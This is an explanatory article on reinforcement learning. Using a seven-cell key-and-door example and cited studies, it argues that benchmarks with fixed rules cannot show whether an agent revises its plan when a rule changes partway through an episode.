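# Adapting to rule changes within an episode in reinforcement learning, and why common benchmarks do not measure it

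## Episodes, rules and policies

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program and sometimes a robot, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. It repeats this cycle, often for millions of steps, while a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Researchers have used RL to master Go, navigate balloons in the stratosphere and make robots walk over difficult ground. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) contrasts these successes with the large amount of experience the methods need.

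The rules of an environment can change while a trained agent is acting in it. For example, a tool might break halfway through a job, or an opponent might switch strategies during a game. The agent must then abandon a rule that has worked well and act on another within the same attempt. Some researchers argue that the usual tests of RL agents do not measure this ability. To assess that argument, we need some terms and a small example.

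### A door and a key

Farama's *Door Key*, an exercise in the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds, puts the agent in a room with a key, a locked door and a goal square behind the door. The logic survives in a single row of seven cells:

| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tile | | start | key | | door | goal |

The tile in cell 1 does nothing yet. The agent can step left or right, pick up the key when it is on the key's cell, and toggle the door when next to it. Toggling opens the door only if the agent carries the key.

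A *state* is a description of the situation so complete that the past adds nothing to it. In this row it consists of the agent's position, whether it carries the key, and whether the door is open. (Strictly, the number of steps taken belongs there too, because the reward will depend on it, but the best move never does.) The *transition function* T gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Here those probabilities are all 0 or 1; a slippery floor would put other numbers in. The *reward function* R(s, a) gives the expected reward for taking action a in state s. With S for the set of states and A for the set of actions, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write the whole as a tuple,

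(S, A, T, R),

and call it a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" stands for the assumption that the next state and reward depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. Many authors add a fifth item, p(s₀), the distribution from which the starting state comes.

An *episode* is one run of the task from a starting state to an end, after which the environment resets. The *return* of an episode adds up its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

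G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) calculates that with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so the agent has a reason to finish sooner. Farama instead makes the reward itself depend on the number of steps. Failure earns 0, and success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). Suppose the row allows 100 steps and γ is 1, so that the return equals the final reward. The quickest solution is right, pick up, right, toggle, right, right, which takes six steps and gives a return of 0.946.

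### The key stops working

Aryan, Liu and Childress (2025), in *AbideGym*, altered Door Key so that the key can go dead partway through an episode, after which stepping on a tile unlocks the door. Carried over to the row of cells, the example has two rules:

- **Key rule:** toggling the door with the key in hand opens it, and the tile does nothing.
- **Tile rule:** stepping on the tile opens the door, and the key does nothing.

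An episode starts under the key rule. At some step the tile rule replaces it, and nothing the agent can see marks the switch.

If the tile rule held from the start, the best plan would be to move two steps left onto the tile and then six steps right through the open door to the goal, which takes eight steps and returns 0.928. The task is harder if the rules change mid-episode. Suppose this change point is at step 4, when the agent has fetched the key and stands in cell 5, beside the door. It toggles, but the door stays shut. The quickest route from there is four cells left to the tile and six cells right to the goal, so the episode takes 14 steps and returns 0.874. An agent that was shown the current rule would have skipped the wasted toggle and finished in 13 steps. If the agent instead keeps toggling until time runs out, its return is 0.

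These figures assume that the agent encountered the tile rule in training. Otherwise it would also have to discover what the tile does, and the number of steps would depend on how it explores.

The switch does not break the MDP formalism, as long as the state includes the rule in force. The change point is then one more transition, from a state with a working key to a state with a dead one. What has gone is the agent's view of the full state. For such cases Kaelbling and colleagues extend the tuple to

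(S, A, T, R, Ω, O),

where Ω is the set of possible observations and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Their illustration is a robot in an office building with unreliable sensors, to which a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. The agent in the row of cells has perfect eyesight by comparison. It sees its position, the key and the door, and lacks only the rule.

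### Policies with and without a past

A *policy*, π, is the agent's way of choosing actions. A memoryless policy π(a | o) assigns probabilities to actions on the basis of the present observation alone. A history-dependent policy π(a | h) uses the *history*, everything the agent has observed, done and earned so far:

hₜ = (o₁, a₁, r₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

An agent that sees the full state does not need the history to act optimally. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan note in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that every finite MDP has an optimal policy that looks only at the current state and always takes the same action there. Hidden state removes that guarantee. At cell 5 in the example, the agent stands by a closed door with the key in its hand. It should toggle under the key rule and walk left under the tile rule. The observation is identical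 in both cases, so a memoryless policy with one fixed action per observation must be wrong in one of them. A history-dependent policy can tell the cases apart, because only one of the two histories contains a toggle that failed.

Singh and colleagues prove that the return lost by acting without memory has no upper limit. Their example has two states that look the same to the agent. In each state, one action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action loses R and leaves the agent where it is. The action that earns R in one state loses R in the other. The best possible return is R/(1 − γ). A memoryless policy that always takes the same action earns R once, at best, and loses R on every later step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the two returns are 10 and −8, and the gap grows in proportion to R. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability at every step does better,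 with an expected return of 0. Alternating the actions, which requires remembering only the last one, returns at least 8.

A history grows with every step, so a practical agent needs a summary of it. The ideal summary is a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states the agent might be in, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each observation. If the agent has computed its belief correctly, knowing more about its past would not help it earn more reward. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with a row of four cells, in which the third is the goal and the other three look alike. Each move goes the wrong way one time in ten. An agent starts with equal probabilities on cells 1, 2 and 4. If it moves east and does not see the goal, it should update these probabilities to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east without seeing the goal, they should be 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. In the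 key-and-tile example, the belief covers just two rules, and a single failed toggle reduces the probability of the key rule to zero because a working key never fails in that environment.

Computing exact beliefs is impractical in most sizeable problems; Murphy calls it "wildly intractable". Model-free methods, which learn a policy without a model of the environment, usually approximate a history-dependent policy with a recurrent neural network or another network with added memory, according to *The act of remembering* (2020).

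### Memory and weights

Training produces a network with a set of *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into actions. For the agent to behave differently after the key fails, something inside it has to change, and that change can happen in two places.

A policy can adapt within an episode through changes in its memory or its weights. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) writes a policy with memory as π_θ(aₜ | oₜ, Cₜ), where θ is the weights and Cₜ is a record of past interaction that fits within a limited budget. The record changes from step to step while the weights stay fixed (θₜ₊₁ = θₜ). If a learning algorithm keeps running while the agent acts, the weights may also change after each new experience. A memoryless policy with frozen weights cannot adapt in either way, so its action probabilities for a given observation stay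 the same for as long as it runs.

RL², a method for training agents on many related tasks, uses a recurrent network, whose memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state that it passes from each step to the next. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the weights stay fixed at test time while the hidden state changes with experience. The hidden state carries over through a set number of episodes on the same task and resets when a new task begins. Beck and colleagues call this series of episodes a *lifetime*. In more ordinary set-ups, the agent clears its memory at the start of every episode, so the lifetime is one episode long.

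If the agent's memory registers the failed toggle, the agent can walk to the tile on the next step. If the memory then resets, the agent relies on keys again in the next episode, which is correct if the key works again. A weight update outlasts the reset, so an agent that has learned not to rely on keys will start the next episode by avoiding a key that may work. The update may also come too late, since learning algorithms typically adjust weights more slowly than memory changes.

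### What a benchmark score averages

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a fixed procedure for testing agents on them. The score is normally an average return. The tester runs the trained agent for N episodes and computes

(G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N) / N.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) did this with CoinRun, a platform game with a single coin at the far end of each level. Each data point is the average reward over 10,000 episodes, and the weights stayed fixed during testing. The coin is the only reward and always has the same value, so the average shows how often the agent reaches it.

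An agent's average score depends heavily on which levels are included. RL researchers long tested agents on the levels they had trained on, where an agent can do well by memorising. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games whose levels a program generates from a number called a seed. In one experiment, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels in each game. In most of the games they became competent at the first several levels, but tests on randomly drawn levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

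The remedy is a train/test split, where the agent trains on one set of levels and is scored on others. Procgen's default protocol allows 500 training levels per game and tests on the full range of levels the generator can produce, with no further training. Such splits revealed a lot of memorising. On CoinRun, agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and the gap between training and test scores was still noticeable at 16,000. On Procgen, closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. To compare agents across the whole suite, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each game's average score to run roughly from 0 to 1, then average over the 16 games to get a single score.

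A seed is an example of a *context*, the variable that selects the layout and rules in force. A family of MDPs that differ only in their context is called a contextual MDP. The key-and-tile row could also have seeds, with a generator varying the length of the row and the positions of the key, door and tile. If an agent trained on 500 such rows under the key rule and then averaged 0.94 over 10,000 new ones, memorised routes would not be enough to explain the score. The agent would have learned to fetch a key and open a door wherever they were, but in all 10,000 rows the key would have worked to the end. Would the 0.94 help predict what the agent does in an episode where the key stops working?

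## Handling a new episode, finding a hidden rule, and noticing that a rule has changed

That test probably isn't much evidence that the agent can adapt to a rule change, since no episode required it to give up on a key. Papers use "adaptation" for several abilities, and three matter here: handling a new episode, finding a hidden rule, and noticing that a rule has changed.

*Across-episode generalisation* means performing well in new episodes whose contexts the agent did not meet in training. The 10,000 new rows measure it.

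*Rule identification* means working out a hidden rule during an episode in which that rule doesn't change. Suppose some rows use the key rule from start to finish, others use the tile rule, and the two kinds look alike. The agent has to test a rule, for example by toggling the door with the key in hand, and go to the tile if the door stays shut.

*Rule revision* means abandoning a rule that held earlier in the same episode and acting on the one that replaced it. This is easier to see if the row has several locked doors. The key opens one door and then stops working, so the agent has to use the tile to get through the next.

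When a door stays shut, an agent should take the same action whether it is identifying a rule or revising one. The two cases differ in what the agent has already seen. For example, a key might jam one time in ten under the key rule and never work under the tile rule. An agent that assumes the rule is fixed starts with a 50% belief in each. When the key opens a door, the agent's belief in the tile rule drops to zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. If the key later stops working, the agent will attribute even twenty failures in a row to jamming. A second agent allows a 5% chance, before each toggle, that the tile rule has permanently replaced the key rule. After the same success, its belief in the tile rule rises to 34% after one failure, 86% after two and 98% after three. The first agent reasons correctly from its assumption, and it would identify rules perfectly if they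 never changed.

In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents scored higher for identifying the inputs that mattered to a hidden rule than for working out how the rule had changed. The agents chose among four actions in cases from fields such as finance and healthcare, and the rule determined which inputs mattered and in which direction. Partway through, without notice, another input replaced one of the relevant ones, and a third reversed its effect. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-6 Sol scored 74 for naming the relevant inputs and 48 for working out what had changed. GPT-6 Luna scored 57 and 10. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the change score compares an agent's account of the rule before the change with its account afterwards, and an error in either account lowers the score.

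### A context that stays and a context that moves

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formal description of across-episode generalisation. Their contextual MDP is a tuple

(S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s₀ | c), p(c)).

C is the set of contexts and p(c) the distribution from which each episode's context comes. S′ holds everything else about the situation, so a full state is a pair (s, c). O is the set of possible observations, and φ(s, c) gives the one that the agent receives. The definition adds a condition:

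T((s, c), a)((s′, c′)) = 0 whenever c′ ≠ c.

In words, neither the agent's actions nor the passage of time can change the context during an episode. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) met this condition in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, where the starting position determined the task for the whole episode. They trained agents on 40 starting positions in a grid of four rooms and tested them on 40 new ones, which differed in features such as the doorways and the agent's location. Agents that had explored more during training did better on the new positions.

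The condition allows adaptation within an episode. Kirk and colleagues define the policy as a function of the history and say that such a policy can adapt to its environment, for example through a recurrent network. Their problem excludes adaptation over several episodes because the objective is the return from a single one. If φ hides the context, a contextual MDP can therefore require rule identification but not rule revision, because a rule change within an episode has probability zero.

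Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context*, drop the condition. Their latent situational MDP is

(S, A, C, X, G, T, R, γ).

C is again the set of contexts, always hidden from the agent. X contains noisy readings of the context that a simulator can supply during training but that are missing afterwards. G is the length of a *segment*, a stretch of steps with one context. At the start of segment h, the environment draws a length Gʰ from a distribution p_G and a context cʰ from p_c. For the next Gʰ steps the transitions and rewards follow

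p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, cʰ) and p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, cʰ),

and then the environment draws both again, without telling the agent. One of their examples is the capacity of a network connection, which hovers around one level for a while and then jumps to another. Each draw ignores the context before it, so the agent cannot predict what comes next. The best it can do is detect a change and respond.

In the key-and-tile row, C has two members. If p_c gives each probability ½, half of all redraws select the rule already in force, so a segment can end without a change point.

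In other models, the new context can depend on the old one. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) models the context as a Markov chain, P(cₜ₊₁ | cₜ), that can change state at any step. Such a chain can represent a key that may permanently stop working. At each step, it moves from the key rule to the tile rule with some small probability, and once there it stays. In a latent situational MDP, the chance of a redraw can also depend on how long the current segment has lasted.

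### Kinds of change

Changes can differ in what they alter, how they unfold and how visible they are. Run and Ding recommend reporting all three, because success with one combination is weak evidence of success with another. The row in the table uses a simplified version of their scheme.

| Question | Answer | Version of the key-and-tile row |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | Reward | Reaching cell 7 stops paying and reaching cell 2 starts |
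| | Dynamics | The floor becomes slippery, so some steps overshoot |
| | Tools and actions | The key goes dead, or "left" and "right" swap |
| | Other players | A second agent that ignored the door begins to lock it |
| How? | Abruptly | The key works up to step 3 and never again |
| | Gradually | The key jams a little more often with every step |
| | Recurrently | Key and tile take turns |
| How visibly? | Announced | A line of text names the rule in force |
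| | Cued | A lamp goes out, and the agent has to know what that means |
| | Silent | The only sign is a door that stays shut |

In the formalism, a slippery floor, a key that stops working and a second agent that interferes are all changes in the transition function T. They are worth listing separately because they make different parts of the agent's history unreliable. After a change in reward, the agent's records of what each action does are still accurate, but its most successful episodes are now bad examples to follow. If "left" and "right" swap, the agent's map is still accurate, but every route it recorded as a series of left and right moves is wrong.

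Other players belong in the table because, from one agent's point of view, they are part of the environment. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that an opponent with a constant strategy can be averaged out by weighting each outcome by the probability of the opponent's move, which leaves an ordinary transition function. When the opponent changes strategy, that function changes too, either abruptly, as when a robot soccer team switches between prepared formations, or slowly, as when the opponent is itself learning. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts algorithms partly by which of these kinds of change they are designed for.

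*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* defines gradual change by a speed limit. For any input i and times t and t′, a gradually changing function f satisfies

|f(i, t) − f(i, t′)| < C|t − t′|

for some constant C. Abrupt change means that f is constant over stretches of time and jumps between them. Strictly, only abrupt change has change points. But the best plan can still flip at a particular step. As the key jams more and more often, there comes a moment when walking to the tile is the quicker bet, and for the agent's behaviour that moment matters more than any other.

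The same review also distinguishes *passive* change, which happens regardless of what the agent does, from *active* change, which depends on the agent's behavior. Change is active in the environment built by Aryan and colleagues, where the key stops working only after the agent has stood still for too long, so an agent that never stands still that long never encounters the change.

### Where an episode ends

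All three definitions depend on where an episode ends, which is a convention. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes inter-episode non-stationarity, where the environment may differ from one episode to the next, from intra-episode non-stationarity, where it may change at any step. Suppose an agent trained with RL² keeps its memory across several episodes, and the key works in episodes 1 to 3 but stops working at the start of episode 4. The rule is fixed within each episode, but the agent enters episode 4 with three episodes of evidence that the key works. If we treat each reset as an ordinary transition that puts the agent back in cell 3, the four episodes become one long episode with a change point.

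*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents this way on simulated trading. The agents lost the record of each episode when it ended but kept the notes and skills they had written. Three episodes followed one market relation, and the next two contradicted it. No rule changed during an episode, but an agent's notes could still be out of date.

If the tester wipes the agent's memory when the rule changes, the agent has no knowledge of the old rule to abandon, even if the episode continues without a break. According to Run and Ding, such a test measures how fast an agent learns a task from scratch and provides little information about how it handles outdated evidence.

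The relevant period is the lifetime, over which the agent keeps its memory. Rule revision is possible whenever a change point falls inside a lifetime, whether or not it coincides with a reset. Weights complicate this slightly because they also store experience. An agent trained for a million steps on working keys has, in a sense, a million steps of outdated evidence in its weights when it first meets a key that doesn't work. It seems sensible to count the lifetime from the start of testing, because otherwise every surprise after training would count as rule revision.

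### Is a changed rule just hidden state?

A more basic objection is that environments never really change. The key-and-tile example already fit into a POMDP once the state included the current rule. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* proves a general version. If an MDP's transitions p(s′ | s, a, t) depend on the time t, we can define a larger state ŝ = (s, t), of which the agent observes only s. The transitions p(ŝ′ | ŝ, a) are then fixed, and the same method works for rewards. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gets a similar result by defining the environment as a function of the whole history, which can represent change over time without any additional formalism. *Forager* (2026) treats rewards that switch periodically as a form of partial observability, because the process behind the switching is hidden.

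If this is right, rule revision is only state estimation, and an agent that notices that a key has stopped working is doing the same kind of thing as a robot working out which corridor it is in.

The POMDP formulation is mathematically correct. An agent with exact beliefs about the larger state would handle a dead key by applying Bayes' rule, with no special faculty for revision. But a contextual MDP with a hidden context is also a POMDP, so the formulation covers both kinds of environment without removing the difference between them. The hidden variable stays fixed for the whole episode in a contextual MDP, while in the other kind of environment it can change. A successful toggle therefore remains good evidence throughout the episode if the variable is fixed, but loses value with time if the variable can change. The jamming key showed what happens to an agent that assumes the variable is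 fixed when it isn't. An agent could make that assumption in any POMDP whose hidden variable never changes without losing reward.

The rewriting is useful for theory because the larger system has well-defined long-run behaviour, but it is less useful for building agents. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* calls the general problem "unwieldy" because the best action may depend on an unlimited amount of history. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020) points out that such a general framework ignores structure that an algorithm could exploit. Chen and colleagues exploited such structure in their algorithm, SeCBAD, which assumes that contexts come in segments. On the harder of their robot-control tasks, SeCBAD clearly outperformed a general-purpose recurrent network.

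Nothing in the environment determines whether a variable is a rule or an ordinary part of the state. Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, describe a delivery robot that carries a load over varied ground. They call the mass of the load context, because it stays constant for the episode, and the friction of the ground hidden state, because it changes along the way. Someone else could call friction part of the rules, since it governs how the wheels move. Similarly, when a key stops working, the change could be described as a new rule or as a change in the key's state, like a battery going flat. A good test of rule revision should give the same result whichever label the designer prefers.

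### Changes that require no revision

An agent can also do well after a change without revising its plan. In the seven-cell row, an agent could follow a fixed routine of fetching the key, walking to the tile, walking back, and toggling the door if it is still shut. This takes 12 steps and returns 0.892 under the key rule, and takes 11 steps and returns 0.901 under the tile rule. Both returns are a little below the best possible, which are 0.946 and 0.928. If the rule changes at step 4, the routine reaches the tile at step 5, just after the tile has started to work, and again returns 0.901. That is higher than the 0.874 obtained by the agent in the earlier example, which tried the key, saw it fail, and changed its plan.

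The routine succeeded because of lucky timing. If the rule had changed at step 8, the agent would have stepped on the tile too early and toggled a dead key at step 10, with nothing left in its routine to try. When a test always changes the rule at the same step, a fixed routine can succeed by this kind of luck. Robustness is also a good goal in itself. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues ask whether an agent should learn the best reply to one opponent or a policy that holds up against a whole class of them, and the answer depends on how much performance the robust policy sacrifices.

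Work on *bandits* puts numbers on this. A bandit is a problem with no states to move between, only K actions, or "arms", with uncertain rewards. Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, let the average rewards change over time and ask when an agent needs to start exploring again. They add up how far an arm falls short of the best arm in each round. The shortfall over an interval from s₁ to s₂ is significant if it reaches

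√(K(s₂ − s₁)).

With four arms and 100 rounds, the threshold is 20, an average of 0.2 per round. An arm is safe to keep playing if it doesn't reach the threshold on any interval. Suk and Kpotufe count a "significant shift" only when no safe arm is left. Until then, an agent that stays with a safe arm loses little, even if the other arms' rewards change a lot.

Many rule changes do not alter which action is best. If the key stops working after the agent has passed through the last door, an agent that never notices the change loses nothing. Suk and Kpotufe show that in bandits, the total movement in rewards can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the best arm stays the same. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) measures the difficulty of a problem by S, the number of times the best arm changes. Over N rounds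 with K arms, its method falls short of the reward from always playing the current best arm by an amount that grows roughly as √(KN(S + 1)), however often the rewards change in other ways.

Even a change of best arm may be too brief to matter. If a new arm is better by δ, but the old one becomes the best again within about 1/δ² rounds (on the order of 100 for δ = 0.1), the change does not count as significant. Very small changes may not matter either. In one run of a simulated four-legged robot, Chen and colleagues found that their algorithm had merged two segments whose target directions were almost identical. A test that scored detection would have counted this as a miss, though it barely affected the robot's performance.

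When a change is announced, the agent only needs to react. If the words "tile rule" appear on the screen, the observation contains the rule, and a memoryless policy can toggle under one message and walk left under the other. Run and Ding say that success in such cases mostly shows that the agent can follow a task description. A reliable cue has a similar effect once the agent has learned what it means. In the original environment of Aryan and colleagues, the orange tile appears only when the key stops working, and the environment also exposes a flag that records the change. A policy could learn to step on the orange tile whenever it appears, without needing to detect that the key had failed.

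### A test for rule revision

In each of these cases, the agent's score after the change gives a misleading answer. A better approach is to ask whether *evidence* of the change improves the agent's behaviour. Lin and colleagues do this with what they call revision gain. They score the agent on a held-out episode under the new relation before it has seen any evidence of the change, and score it on the same episode again afterwards. Then they subtract the difference for a baseline agent that keeps nothing between episodes:

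gain = (Y_after − Y_before) − (Y⁰_after − Y⁰_before),

where Y is the agent's score and Y⁰ the baseline's.

The same idea works within an episode if the tester can copy the agent's memory:

1. Run the agent under the old rule until its actions show that it relies on that rule, for instance by opening a door with the key.
2. Change the rule silently and leave the agent's memory alone. Use a change after which the old plan does clearly worse than an oracle, an agent that knows the current rule, and vary the step at which it happens.
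3. Copy the memory at the change point and again k steps later. (If the agent learns while acting, copy the weights too.) Start both copies from the same state under the new rule and compare their returns.
4. Repeat the run without the change, and compare the two copies under the old rule. The later copy should do no worse.

Suppose both copies start in cell 5 of the original row, with the key in hand, the door shut, the tile rule in force and ten steps left. The early copy toggles first and runs out of time one step short of the goal. The later copy remembers a failed toggle, so it goes straight to the tile and reaches the goal on its last step.

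A robust policy shows no such gain, because it does equally well with either memory. There is also no gain if the observation signals the change or if the best action stays the same. It does not matter whether the change coincides with a reset, provided the memory survives, or whether the designer calls the key's condition a rule or a state. Step 4 is needed because some agents abandon rules indiscriminately. An agent that forgets everything after a few steps will soon stop using a key whether or not it still works.

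These four steps do not yet separate revision from identification, because seeing a key fail would also help an agent that had learned nothing about keys. To separate them, the tester needs another run in which the new rule holds from the start and the agent's memory is empty. Wang and colleagues make a looser comparison by removing the change, which raises their agents' accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on average. That figure combines the effect of having to abandon the old rule with the effect of having to learn a second one. An agent that starts with an empty memory also has to learn the new rule, but it has no old rule to abandon. If it gets close to the oracle in 5 steps, and the agent that once relied on the key takes 30, the outdated evidence accounts for the extra 25 steps.

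## Why a test with fixed rules cannot show whether an agent revises

Measuring rule revision in this way requires a change point, and a fixed-rule benchmark has none. One might still expect an agent that handles thousands of new layouts to cope with a broken key too. Aryan and colleagues think such benchmarks leave adaptation within an episode largely untested. Four premises are enough to make the case:

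1. In a fixed-rule benchmark, the context stays constant throughout each episode.
2. A score depends only on what the agent does at histories the benchmark can produce.
3. If the rules are deterministic, no such history contains good evidence for a rule followed by evidence against it.
4. Two policies can agree on all of those histories and still act differently after a rule change.

So two agents can earn the same score and do opposite things when a rule changes.

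The context is constant within an episode by definition, as in the contextual MDP of Kirk and colleagues. But for an agent that keeps its memory across episodes, the context has to stay constant for the agent's whole lifetime.

A score averages returns over the benchmark's contexts, and the policy affects it only through π(aₜ | hₜ), the probabilities it gives to actions at the histories that occur. If two policies give the same probabilities at all of those histories, their first actions have the same distribution, and so do the histories they face at step 2 and every later step. Their returns then have the same distribution, so their averages, success rates and worst cases all match.

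Under a deterministic key rule, a key that has opened one door will open the next. The history "the key worked, then it failed" has probability zero, so what a policy would do after it has no effect on the policy's score. An agent with a perfect score would keep that score even if we added the instruction "if a key that has worked ever fails, stand still until time runs out".

### Two agents with the same score

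The standing-still agent is contrived, but the same point holds for a more natural pair. The row of cells now has two locked doors, with the goal just behind the second. The key is one step to the right of the start, and the tile is 1 to 10 steps to the left. The cell in front of the first door is 1 to 10 steps from the key, and the cell in front of the second door is 1 to 10 steps from the first door. All combinations of these three distances give 1,000 layouts. The step limit and the reward are the same as before.

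The *key-only agent* fetches the key and toggles each door until it opens. The *switching agent* does the same, except that after two failed toggles at a door it walks to the tile and comes back. (It learned about the tile somewhere else.)

While the key works, the two agents make identical moves. They take 18 steps on average and both score 0.838.

Now suppose that in a random half of the episodes, the key stops working once it has opened the first door, and stepping on the tile opens the second door instead. In those episodes, the key-only agent toggles until time runs out and earns 0, while the switching agent needs 56 steps on average and earns 0.496. Across all episodes, the key-only agent's expected score is 0.419 and the switching agent's is 0.667.

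### Fixed layouts and fixed rules

More layouts would not have revealed the difference. Even a million would only give a more precise measurement of the gap between the agents, which is exactly zero under the key rule.

A single layout is enough to distinguish the two agents if the key can break. In a layout with the tile two steps to the left of the start and the other two distances one step each, both agents score 0.919 while the key works. When it breaks, the switching agent scores 0.802 and the key-only agent scores 0. A fixed rule hides this difference even if the layout varies. Varying the layout guards against memorised routes, which are a separate problem.

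Kirk and colleagues make a related criticism of benchmarks that rely entirely on generated levels. The tester picks a seed without controlling what it varies, so the only real choice is how many seeds to train on. They recommend adding factors that the tester can set directly. In the row of cells, one such factor could be whether the key works. The tester could then run some episodes with a working key and others with a broken one, but as long as the context stays constant within each episode, no key would stop working partway through.

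### Contradictory evidence under fixed rules

The premise about contradictory evidence is the weakest of the four. Even deterministic rules can surprise an agent that can't see everything that determines whether an action works. Suppose the key fits only the first door, and the second opens only from the tile. No rule changes, but the agent sees the key work and then fail, as it does when the key breaks. The switching agent again earns 0.496 and the key-only agent 0. A benchmark with such hidden exceptions may test something close to revision, even if its designers call the rules fixed.

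Random failures also produce contradictory histories. If the key jams one time in ten and the rules never change, the switching agent will sometimes see two jams in a row and walk to a tile that does nothing. If it makes at most one such trip per episode and then sticks with the key, it scores 0.831, while the key-only agent scores 0.836. If the key jams half the time, the scores are about 0.70 and 0.82. This fixed-rule test separates the two agents, but it gives the higher score to the one that fails after a rule change.

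The scoring is reasonable for this test. Keys jam but never break permanently, so leaving for the tile is a mistake. How many failures justify switching depends on how often keys jam and how often they break. The score is misleading when people use it to predict how an agent will perform where keys do break.

Training on such a benchmark could also remove the habit of switching. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examined models that had learned from a corpus of games when to switch from a default tool to a hammer. With a rule that changed 5% of the time, a model gave the hammer a 22% probability after one failure and 56% after two. Bayes' rule gives 21% and 57%. After reinforcement learning on outcomes, the models switched more where switching helped, going from 56% to 77% after two failures, and stopped switching where it did not help. Switching never helps under a fixed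 rule with random jams.

### Tests with hidden rules

A test with a fixed but hidden rule is harder to dismiss. Suppose half of the episodes use the tile rule from the start, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest. In those episodes, the key-only agent never gets through the first door, while the switching agent gives up on the key after two failures. The test therefore separates the two agents without any rule changing mid-episode.

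It does not tell the switching agent from a *committed agent*, which tries the tile after two failures at the first door but then trusts whichever rule opened that door for the rest of the episode. These are the expected scores over the 1,000 layouts, with deterministic rules:

| Test | Key-only agent | Committed agent | Switching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key works throughout | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.838 |
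| Tile rule from the start in half the episodes | 0.419 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| Key breaks between the doors in half the episodes | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0.667 |

The committed agent identifies the rule as well as the switching agent does, but once the key breaks, it does as badly as the key-only agent. Its design is still reasonable, because trusting a proven rule does no harm as long as rules last the whole episode.

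### Could the scores predict revision anyway?

The argument so far is a logical one, and the gap it identifies may not matter in practice. Training does not pick policies at random from all those compatible with a score, so the agents that do best under fixed rules may also tend to cope with changes. A thermometer similarly measures the length of a column of liquid, which people rightly read as temperature.

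Even before looking at any data, there is some reason to doubt that a high score on a fixed-rule test shows that an agent can revise. When the agent sees the full state and the rules never change, a memoryless policy can earn the best possible score. With frozen weights, however, that policy can't react to a silent rule change. The key-only agent is therefore about the simplest policy that training could produce, and nothing in its training would penalize it.

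Knowing how an agent was trained may not show whether it revises either. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, a model's switching had to succeed often enough before reinforcement learning would strengthen it. Of 210 training runs, 138 learned none of nine rules, 53 learned all nine and only 19 fell in between. Two runs with the same configuration could have different results.

Existing data on whether the abilities go together point both ways. Wang and colleagues ran seven language models on hidden-rule tasks with and without an unannounced change. The models rank almost identically in the two conditions, and the correlation between the scores is 0.97. The exception is at the top:

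| Model | Rule stays fixed | Rule changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 67.6 | 52.9 | 14.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62.5 | 61.9 | 0.6 |

Anyone who chose between these two models by their fixed-rule scores would have picked the wrong one for a changing environment. The correlation also overstates how well the fixed-rule test predicts whether a model adapts to a change. Scores in the changing condition include decisions made before the change, so the two conditions partly measure the same thing. The models also range from an 8-billion-parameter Llama that barely beats random choice to far stronger systems, and almost any two tests of reasoning would correlate across a range that wide.

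Lin and colleagues kept the base model the same and varied how the agent stored its experience. Across nine methods, the correlation between improvement on similar unseen tasks and revision gain after two episodes of counterevidence was only 0.04. The method with the worst result on the unseen tasks, which stores single pieces of evidence, had the highest revision gain. However, nine methods are few, and none revised reliably, so noise could be hiding a real relationship. General ability may help with everything, with fixed-rule scores predicting little about revision once ability is held constant. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it is a guess from sixteen data points.

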